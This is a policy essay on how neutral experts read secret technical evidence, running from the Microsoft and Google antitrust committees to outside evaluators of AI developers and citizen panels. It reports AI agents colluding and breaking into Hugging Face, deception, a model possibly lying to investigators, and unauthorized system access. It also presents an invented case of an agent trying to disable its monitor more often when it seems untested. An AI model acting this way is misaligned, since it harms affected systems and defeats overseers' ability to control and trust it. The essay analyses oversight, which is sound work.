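*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for the later Google committee, describes how the Microsoft committee operated. The Microsoft committee grew from three members to 40 people by 2006, with offices near Microsoft's in Bellevue, Washington, and in Palo Alto, California. Its engineers regularly read source code, interviewed employees, and tested Windows Vista and a new version of the browser before their release. They also recorded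 the messages passing between Windows computers and servers and checked them against Microsoft's documentation, using programs that interpreted each message according to that documentation. When a message did not fit, the committee logged the mistake as a "technical documentation issue" for Microsoft to fix.

This method can find errors in what the owner discloses, but it cannot find protocols that the owner has left out and that never appear in the recorded traffic. The committee therefore hired a firm to develop ways to search the Windows source code for protocols that Microsoft should have considered including, according to Justice Department and Microsoft's *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007). A second firm reviewed Microsoft's own audit. Few court experts have had the time or the access to check the owner's selection this way.

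The committee found thousands of problems, but it could not make Microsoft fix them quickly. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (January 2008), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who supervised the judgments, concluded that Microsoft had, practically speaking, "never complied" with the duty. She also called the committee one of the most successful parts of the judgments and praised Microsoft for its cooperation. Microsoft had cooperated by giving the committee access and negotiating over each problem, so the plaintiffs never asked her to find a violation, but for years it did not commit enough people to the work. She blamed Microsoft for an "inexcusable delay" and extended the expiring parts of the judgments to November 2009. Oversight lasted until 2011.

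Part of the trouble was that Microsoft did not fully understand its own system, because it had never documented the protocols systematically and engineers who knew them had left. Arnao and colleagues describe the committee's work as a massive reverse-engineering effort. Microsoft paid for all of the work, and its documentation staff grew from 10 people to about 800 by late 2008, partly because European regulators were making similar demands.

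Over time the committee's engineers began to help repair the documents as well as criticize them, and Microsoft adopted some of their text unchanged. This probably sped up the project, but it left the committee checking its own work. It is the clearest sign in the Microsoft case that reviewers grew close to the company, and it happened because they were trying to help, not because they received favors. Late in the project, the committee shifted some effort from correcting known problems back to finding new ones. The number of new problems jumped in December 2010, and the Justice Department (2011) explained that the documents had not become worse. Staff had worked long overtime hours and read many more pages than usual, while the number of problems per page had stayed about the same. Published totals from a secret review are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the reviewers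 read.

The public did get such totals from the regular status reports that the plaintiffs and Microsoft filed, but it heard nothing directly from the committee. The settlement barred members from making public statements and kept their findings and testimony out of court. Microsoft agreed to an exception for some of the protocol work in 2007. The ban on testimony probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, since nothing they told the committee could appear as evidence against the company. It also prevented anyone from cross-examining the committee. No leak of Microsoft's code from the committee is publicly known.

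Much of the favorable account comes from people who were involved. Arnao and colleagues rely heavily on the study *Antitrust Enforcement and Big Tech*. One of its three authors, Ron Schnell, ran the committee from 2005 to 2011, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Making Big Tech Antitrust Remedies Stick Beyond the Courtroom*. The judge's praise is better evidence, because she also heard from Microsoft and was willing to criticize the results. But no one has tested how many faults the committee missed.

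### Google's technical committee

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in online search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on December 5, orders Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with results and advertisements. It also creates a five-member committee modeled on Microsoft's.

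The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one committee member, and a majority of those three chooses the other two. Each side can challenge the other's choice only for failing to meet the judgment's requirements, such as having relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Members may question employees, copy documents, enter buildings and use any system that Google's staff can use. They may also study and interact with Google's source code and algorithms after signing a confidentiality agreement. Google pays for the committee's work and violates the judgment if it does not pay promptly. It can ask the judge to reject a recommendation, but it has no general right to refuse access.

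PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026) reports that the Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, the committee's chair; the states chose Gerry Campbell; and Google chose John Abowd, a professor. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* lists the other two members as Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive.

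Mehta described the committee as an "instrument" to help the Justice Department enforce the judgment, Courthouse News reported. It sends written reports to the plaintiffs, every three months at first, and must tell them at once if it suspects a violation. Google does not control the committee, but the committee is not neutral in the way a court-appointed expert is, because it does not owe both sides the same service. This arrangement is appropriate for a company that has already lost its case, but a company that had done nothing wrong would have more reason to object to a reviewer who reported to its opponent.

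The judgment called for all five members within 60 days, but the first three could not begin until March 30, 2026, almost four months after the judgment, because they and the parties were still negotiating contracts. In a dispute over pay, the plaintiffs wanted full-time members on salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members on terms closer to those of expert witnesses. A company that pays the reviewers but cannot choose most of them still has some influence through the number of hours it agrees to fund.

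The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) gives the position on May 4:

- Google had sent its first draft of the source code agreement on April 14, and the plaintiffs were still reviewing it.
- The committee had asked on April 2 for Google's advice on security standards and an interview with a knowledgeable employee. More than a month later it had received neither.
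- The committee had demanded documents about Google's existing supply contracts on April 27, and Google had produced some of them four days later.
- Competitors were unlikely to receive any data before late fall 2026.

These are the plaintiffs' words, but the dates are easy to check and do not all count against Google. They suggest that after a court grants access to source code, agreement is still needed on who may read the code, where, and under what security. Mehta had expected setting up the committee to take one of the judgment's six years. Arnao and colleagues expect Google to resist in less obvious ways too, and cite France, whose competition authority fined the company partly for failing to cooperate with a monitoring trustee. Some of the blueprint's contributors work for companies with an interest in the outcome, including the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, but the French decision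 is public.

The committee also receives other companies' secrets. A competitor might complain about Google or submit a business plan to qualify for its data, and Google wanted its lawyers to see everything from outsiders that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. Mehta mostly refused because he feared that competitors would then tell the committee less. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29 gives Google the reasons for a recommendation and the outside material that the committee relied on for its important points, and lets Google ask for more. Google must therefore trust the committee to recognize whether any of the other material might have helped Google's case. May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that Mehta sided with Google in June on another request, for more information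 about the committee.

Members and staff of the committee may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining, and may not work for one during their service or for a year afterward, unless the judge approves. "Competitor" includes any company that offers a generative AI product in the United States. The Justice Department and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of August 14 proposes a list of named companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An engineer who joined the committee would therefore give up working for most of the best-known employers in the field for a year after leaving. The rule makes it harder for a company to reward a friendly reviewer with a job, but it may also put off the people best able to understand the code. The parties also proposed protecting staff from having to testify about their work, a protection the judgment already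 gives members.

The public will learn little from the committee because its reports are confidential and its members may not make public statements. It is too early to look for leaks or capture. Both sides have appealed, but the committee formed anyway.

### Neutral inspectors in Japan and Germany

Patent courts in Japan and Germany give experts access for a much shorter time. A company that suspects a competitor of secretly using its patented manufacturing process often cannot prove it, because the evidence is inside the competitor's factory. The court can send a neutral expert to inspect the factory.

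Japan introduced its procedure in October 2020. After a patent owner has sued, the judge may appoint a technical expert to enter the defendant's premises, ask questions, examine documents, and run or measure the machines. The patent owner must first show good reason to suspect infringement and that there is no other adequate way to get the evidence. The judge must also hear the defendant's views and consider the burden the inspection would place on it. The defendant sees the expert's report first and can ask the judge to black out trade secrets before the patent owner reads it. An expert who reveals a secret commits a crime. If the defendant refuses to let the expert in, the judge may treat the patent owner's claim about the disputed fact as true.

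In patent disputes, German judges, especially in Düsseldorf, can order an expert to inspect the other side's premises before any lawsuit and without warning. The expert is often a patent attorney and arrives with the patent owner's outside lawyers, who must keep what they see secret even from their own client. A bailiff can enforce entry. The owner of the premises can then identify trade secrets, and the judge decides how much of the expert's report the patent owner may read.

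| | Who chooses | Who pays | Can the owner of the secret refuse? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court advisers | The presiding judges, subject to clearance | The court | The government can deny clearance or claim privilege | Some redacted opinions and a yearly count |
| Microsoft committee | Each side chose one member, and those two chose the third | Microsoft | Not without breaking the judgment | Status reports from the parties |
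| Google committee | Three parties choose one member each, and those members choose two more | Google | Not without breaking the judgment | Status reports from the parties, and court orders |
| Japanese inspector | The judge | The parties, as a cost of the case | Yes, but the judge may then accept the other side's claim | Usually only what appears in a judgment |
| German expert | The judge, often on the patent owner's suggestion | The patent owner at first, then usually the loser | No; a bailiff can enforce entry | Usually only what appears in a later judgment |

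Inspection is an established part of patent practice in Germany, though there are no regular official figures on its use. Lawyers who wrote about the Japanese procedure in its first years reported no case in which a judge had ordered an inspection. Japan's stricter conditions probably explain much of the difference. The Japanese power may still have some effect if defendants hand over evidence to avoid an inspection, but such cases are hard to count.

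Neither procedure has produced a well-known leak. An expert who visits a factory for a day has little chance to grow close to its owner, but also sees only one day's production. In Germany the expert arrives unannounced, which makes it harder for the owner to prepare. Microsoft's committee got much the same protection by staying for years and testing each new version.

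## Outside evaluators who read AI developers' unpublished evidence

Courts ordered Microsoft and Google to give their technical committees access, but frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether outsiders may read their secrets. The fullest public accounts of what such outsiders see come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

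METR gets most of its funding from donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's list of updates. Unlike Microsoft's committee, its reviewers therefore don't depend on the companies they review for their pay, but they still need those companies to invite them.

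### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports arguing that its models carry little risk of catastrophe. The first dealt with sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the outside check worked. From August 20 to late October, a small team compared the full text with the version that Anthropic planned to publish. The team also received an internal critique by Anthropic's own staff, sample test data, and answers to its questions. Anthropic asked it to judge the redactions on four points:

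1. what kind of information they removed, and how much;
2. whether the reasons given to the public were sound;
3. whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
4. whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were small, each was marked in the public version, and METR found them justified. METR asked Anthropic to summarize some hidden material on how far the new models differed from earlier ones. Readers of the final version learned that METR had received these details, but not what they were. Kenneth Bass did similar work on the hostage rescue files, but he reported to a judge who could order the government to explain itself, whereas METR could only make recommendations.

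The team also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and their absence from its reasoning becomes weaker evidence that it has none. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When the team asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Cross-examination can expose this kind of error, though here the company had to find it in its own records. The team also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview when it published.

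The next review took a month. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its full report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and answered more than two dozen questions. The reviewers accepted all five redactions, but noted that one passage labeled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found the argument for it less convincing, because the main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. They also said they were more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could observe without access to secret evidence.

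METR's (2026) online summary gives a lay reader the verdict and the main objections in about a page. It is hard to follow without knowing terms such as "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it.

A review of redactions does not cover evidence that a developer leaves out of its report without marking the omission. Unlike a redaction, such an omission does not show readers where something is missing. The reviewers of the Opus 4.6 report did not consider whether Anthropic should have published what it had told them only in private messages. Anthropic's assessment of the danger of AI taking over AI research also relied on private evidence, though it had no marked redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not examine the decision to leave that evidence out. METR's original review (2026) had found that Anthropic's report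 did not adequately support its conclusion, so these reviewers were willing to criticize Anthropic in public.

The terms of publication have varied. Anthropic could veto the Opus 4.6 review entirely, and the reviewers reworded one point to reveal less about the model's training. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the same power over a light review of another risk report that October but redacted nothing. Reviewers had more freedom in a broader exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the team test internal models and read private evidence about the risk that agents might escape control. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its secrets METR could disclose, but none had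 editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data that Anthropic gave the reviewers so that they could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public can check very little of the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The reviewers were allowed to disclose the redactions, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. A second expert's interpretation would therefore be especially useful, but the redactions leave outside experts with little to work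 from.

Even so, readers learned of one important disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A lay reader can understand this dispute but cannot tell who is right. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

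### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the study in detail.

On July 29, the three investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as whether the agents had worked together and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied computing credits, and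 the investigators used about $400,000 worth.

The evaluators were scheduled to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke with nine of its researchers but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible to its own researchers as well.

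On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by keyword. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196, using a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack took shape. To see whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Even a small sample makes this a strong test. If 5 percent of the messages had come from missing agents, 100 random messages would have included at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time:

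1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

The test could not detect messages that agents had sent by other routes, although the investigators found signs that there were few of them. Like the search for missing protocols at Microsoft, the test checked the owner's selection of evidence.

The investigators had less control over how they read the material. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second assistant that reviewed the episode suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied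 to them. A court would be unlikely to let an expert have an associate of the accused read the evidence, but without such help the investigators could not have covered this much material in the time they had.

OpenAI could redact any private information from the published report, but the investigators could describe the main terms of their access and tell readers if a redaction had removed something important. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented.

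The public report explains in fairly plain language that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also lists the investigation's weaknesses. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the report's length as 91 pages, and OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day. The two accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis.

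Preparing evidence for an outside reader can uncover mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real computer systems without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

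### Objections to the evaluators' independence

Readers on the forum LessWrong who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but criticized the conditions they worked under. One thought the team was much too small and its questions too narrow. Another argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it, end the free credits, or invite no one next time. This reader wanted a neutral body with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes.

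The complaint about scope is partly overstated. METR gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, not July 7–13 as commenters and Fortune described it, though nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. But the investigators confirm the complaint about goodwill. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers cannot tell what a reviewer with a legal right of entry would have written differently.

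METR also has ties to developers and governments through its staff and funders. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the same companies' models, donates to METR and partners with it, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. METR says that independent funding helps keep its research accurate, and that it tries to avoid conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain. Its government ties are less worrying than company money would be, but they make agreement between METR and a government tester weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

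Developers worry that outside evaluators will leak their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

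In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not claimed to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. People who cite its reviews as proof that someone is supervising the developers are therefore claiming more than METR does.

### How much access an evaluator needs

Research on AI auditing usually classifies access by what the evaluator can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, distinguishes black-box from white-box access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Testing of this kind alone had missed the Alcotest's overflow. With white-box access to the model's internal workings, an evaluator can trace how it reached an answer or retrain it to check for hidden abilities. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data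 and the developer's own test results.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports relied heavily on outside-the-box access. A reviewer with this kind of access can spot a weak argument but has to trust many of the underlying figures. In the 2025 pilot, for example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, ranging from a limited audit that relies largely on the developer's word to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. A six-day evaluation at OpenAI using data the company supplied would fall toward the lower end. Such a scale would be useful to lay readers because the word "independent" alone doesn't indicate how much an evaluator could check.

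### Government testing in Britain and the European code

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its staff test models from the leading developers under voluntary agreements, often before release and sometimes in versions that the public cannot use. In one cybersecurity test, the institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards and deliberately connected it to the internet, where the model took a series of unauthorized actions. The institute reported the incident on August 4, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The report revealed a failure in the institute's own test as well as in the company's product. The institute is publicly funded, so it does not depend on developers for money, but they could still withdraw from the agreements.

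The European Union relies partly on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models and also have them tested by qualified independent evaluators, whom the developers choose. They may skip the independent testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter because few people have the skills and many of them work for developers.

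The EU's AI Act is binding and goes further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce a provision that lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined. Of the arrangements for AI described here, this is the closest to a court-appointed expert with compelled access, but it gives nobody a right to cross-examine the expert.

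| Evaluator | What they see | Who chooses them | Who pays | Time | Developer's power over publication | What a lay reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic pilot, 2025 | Full report, internal critique, answers to questions | Anthropic | METR's donors | About ten weeks | Review before publication; made no changes | Verdict, objections, opinion on redactions |
| METR, Opus 4.6 report, 2026 | Full report, internal critique, answers to questions | Anthropic | METR's donors | About four weeks | Veto and redaction; one point reworded | Verdict, objections, opinion on redactions |
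| METR, four developers, 2026 | Internal models and private evidence | METR ran the exercise; the companies agreed to join | METR's donors | One-month assessment period | Could withhold secrets; no editorial control | Findings about the four companies |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI incident, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | OpenAI | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | Six days on site | Redaction of private information | What the agents did, and the limits of the inquiry |
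| METR, Anthropic research, 2026 | Private risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic | METR's donors | Published about three months after the August report | Redaction of private information | Conclusions, but little of the best evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes unreleased or without safeguards | The government, with the developer's consent | The government | Varies by test | Depends on the agreement | Selected results and incident reports |
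| Evaluators under the EU code | Enough of the model to test it | The developer | Left to the parties | Varies by test | Depends on the agreement | Possibly only a summary |

### American proposals and lawsuits

No US federal law requires frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how far they used such evaluators, but not to use any. In early December 2026, three major proposals before Congress would each have created a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Those evaluators could stay for years, as Microsoft's committee did, and would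 not depend on the company to invite them back. However, they would answer to the regulator, so a company might see them more as investigators than as neutral interpreters.

Legal investigations can already compel some disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A judge in that case could appoint an expert or special master to examine the agents' transcripts, but the suit was less than three weeks old in early December.

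There is no well-known example of a court appointing a neutral expert or special master to explain a frontier AI developer's secret technical evidence. In the main copyright disputes, courts have relied on the parties' own experts. When the *New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI, the newspapers' experts searched OpenAI's training data on machines the company provided. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased some of the search results, apparently by accident. The newspapers noticed because their own experts had been doing the searching, and those experts had to redo part of the work.

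## Whether a neutral intermediary could serve a citizen panel on frontier AI

Several writers have proposed citizen panels on AI, mostly to set general rules. Panel members can use public information to debate which risks they will accept, but deciding whether a company may release a particular model depends on test results that the company holds.

### What the published proposals ask citizens to decide

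In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) imagined a global assembly that would agree on limits for AI and write a bill of rights, while local assemblies worked out specific policies. They left the design to leaders in AI and participatory democracy, and wanted former members of citizens' assemblies to help govern the process.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes a faster plan. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask huge numbers of people what they want from AI. Groups would then deliberate online, and citizens' assemblies would revise the result, which would not be legally binding. The chatbots would be intermediaries of a kind, and Landemore warns that they are not neutral. If a single model wrote a single draft, there would be no independent record to check it against, while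 several models arguing with one another might at least leave a record of their disagreements. By the same reasoning, two human reviewers would be better than one.

A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed something closer to a release decision: a citizens' assembly that would set the pace of development. They argue that rival companies and countries would slow down together if each trusted the others to do the same, which requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. In their view, evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits cannot reassure a rival. But an assembly cannot read a company's files itself, and if it relied on a neutral reader, rivals would have to trust the reader as well as the assembly.

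*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes the clearest role for an intermediary. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values a model should follow, and a developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would help prepare the briefing, analyze the candidate constitutions and test models trained on them. CAISI would not vote, but Frazier gives nobody else the job of challenging its analysis.

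One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* would give citizen assemblies binding power over unacceptable risks and deployment standards. Members would hear competing views from experts, and a technical body would put their decisions into practice. One Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for such assemblies, cites a poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels helping to set AI rules. The proposal mostly avoids the problem of secrecy, because the assemblies would not approve individual classified operations.

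Other plans assume there will be few secrets. Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several citizens' juries working in parallel, one of them on safety, and an open ledger recording every hearing, vote and expert briefing. The proposal for AIRA, a global regulator with an assembly chosen by lot, calls for companies to be open with the public about all their decisions and actions. Neither approach would work for test results that could help someone defeat a safeguard.

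An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, argues that assemblies should say in advance how much risk society will accept and what officials may do in an emergency, and should judge afterward whether institutions acted properly. It argues against having assemblies diagnose technical incidents, because this takes speed and specialized knowledge and sharing the details could be dangerous. A release decision involves both kinds of question, since it requires a technical finding about what the model does and a judgment about whether the risk is worth taking.

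A narrow decision may also suit a panel better. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, complains that global public consultations often produce recommendations too broad to carry out. Citizens' juries of 12 to 24 people work best with a clearly defined question, according to *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022). Whether a company may release a particular model is such a question, but it is also the one that depends most on secret evidence. One Project, Frazier, Vergne and Landemore all leave open how members should weigh evidence they may not see.

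### What a court has that a panel would need

Courts provide five conditions that allow neutral intermediaries to work. The last column of the table is inferred from the court cases, because no legislature has set up a panel of this kind.

| Condition | In court | A citizen panel today | What a law would need to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel evidence | A judge can order a company to produce its files and penalize a refusal | None | A duty to open the files to the intermediary, and no release if the developer refuses |
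| Opposing parties | Each side has a motive to find mistakes | Witnesses may disagree, but usually without access to secrets | A paid critic who may read the files |
| A narrow written task | The judge sets it out in an order | The organizers can write one | A requirement to publish it |
| Someone who can inspect the original | The judge | Nobody | A judge or inspector with full access |
| Appeal | A higher court can correct mistakes | Usually none | A right to have a court review the procedure |

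Only the written task is within the organizers' power today. A developer could grant the rest by contract, except an appeal to a court, which would need some legal basis. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar path for outside supervision of AI companies, starting with publication, then a contract that lets an outsider stop a release, and finally a law. A contract could start sooner than a law, but the developer could decline to renew it after an unwelcome decision.

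In the United States, a standing panel with the power to block releases might also face a constitutional challenge if its members were chosen by lottery. Under the Constitution, only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint people to continuing federal positions with significant authority. A safer design would have the panel advise a regulator, who would have to follow the advice or publish reasons for rejecting it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would probably apply to such a panel. It generally requires open meetings, but an agency can close the parts that deal with trade secrets or classified material.

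AI companies currently decide whether to deploy their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that its executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would leave that decision with the companies. It proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend precautions, but not that CAISI approve or block releases. OpenAI uses "democratic" to mean decisions made through representative government, not citizen panels.

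OpenAI's proposal also shows why the rule for late reviews matters. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A citizen panel would face the same problem, and a developer that expected the panel to miss its deadline would have little reason to answer the intermediary's questions quickly. If the developer instead had to wait for the panel's decision, a slow panel could delay a safe and useful product for months. A compromise would be to pause the deadline only while the intermediary waits for something the developer has failed to provide.

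### One release decision, three intermediaries

Suppose a law requires a panel of 24 citizens to decide whether a new AI agent can be released. The agent does office work on its own while a separate program, the monitor, checks for dangerous actions. The developer has run 600 tests in which the agent had a chance to switch off the monitor. The test records are secret because they show how the monitor works, which would help someone defeat it.

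The developer gives written reasons for releasing the agent, as the European code requires according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). One reason is that the agent tried to switch off the monitor in only 1 percent of tests. The full (invented) results are as follows:

| Type of test | Tests | Attempts to switch off the monitor | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 500 | 0 | 0% |
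| Long tasks in which the agent wrote that it might be in a test | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Long tasks in which it wrote nothing of the kind | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All tests | 600 | 6 | 1% |

The developer's figure is correct, but customers will mostly give the agent long tasks, where the rate was 6 percent. The third row may be the best guide to how the agent will behave when nobody is testing it, but it contains only 20 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. The developer also has a serious case, because the monitor stopped all six attempts. The panel can allow the release, allow it for short tasks only, or ask for more tests.

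The first option is a master like Kenneth Bass in the hostage rescue case, who reads all the records, picks examples of each type and states the arguments on both sides without recommending anything. Members would hear both that the monitor has never failed and that the attempts came in the kind of work the agent will mostly do. They would also read a few edited transcripts, which might mislead them. If six of the twelve showed an attempt, a member could conclude that the agent misbehaves half the time, so the master should print the number of tests in each group next to the examples.

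Members could compare the two sets of arguments and ask for other ways of dividing up the results. But if the master had not thought to separate the second and third rows, they would have no sign that anything was missing. Members would still decide whether the risk was acceptable. Choosing which differences between tests they learned about would give the master considerable power, though less than recommending an answer would.

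The second option is an expert who gives an opinion and answers questions, as under Rule 706. The expert would tell members, for example, that the agent is safe to release while the monitor is running. A critic who had never seen the records could ask how many tests resembled customers' work and what happened in them, and the answer would reveal the 6 percent figure. But the critic would probably need to read the transcripts to learn that the agent often wrote about being tested, and so know to ask for the 20 percent figure.

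Questioning would give members their best chance to catch a misleading summary, if the critic had access to the files. But members would still find it hard to reject the expert's conclusion. In the federal study of 1993, outcomes nearly always matched the court-appointed expert's advice, although mock-jury experiments have given mixed results on whether jurors defer to such experts. The word "safe" would also contain an unstated judgment about risk, as "no serious fault" did in the pump case. The organizers could reduce this problem by asking the expert only how often the agent is likely to try to switch off the monitor, how often the monitor is likely to fail, and how sure the expert is of each answer.

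The third option is a private adviser. Members could ask basic questions without embarrassment, and the adviser could speak frankly because no outsider would be listening. But suppose a member asks whether 1 percent is good, and the adviser replies that it is low for this kind of test. With no outsider present, members could catch a mistake only if one of them thought to ask, "One percent of what?" The adviser might decide the matter without either the members or the adviser noticing.

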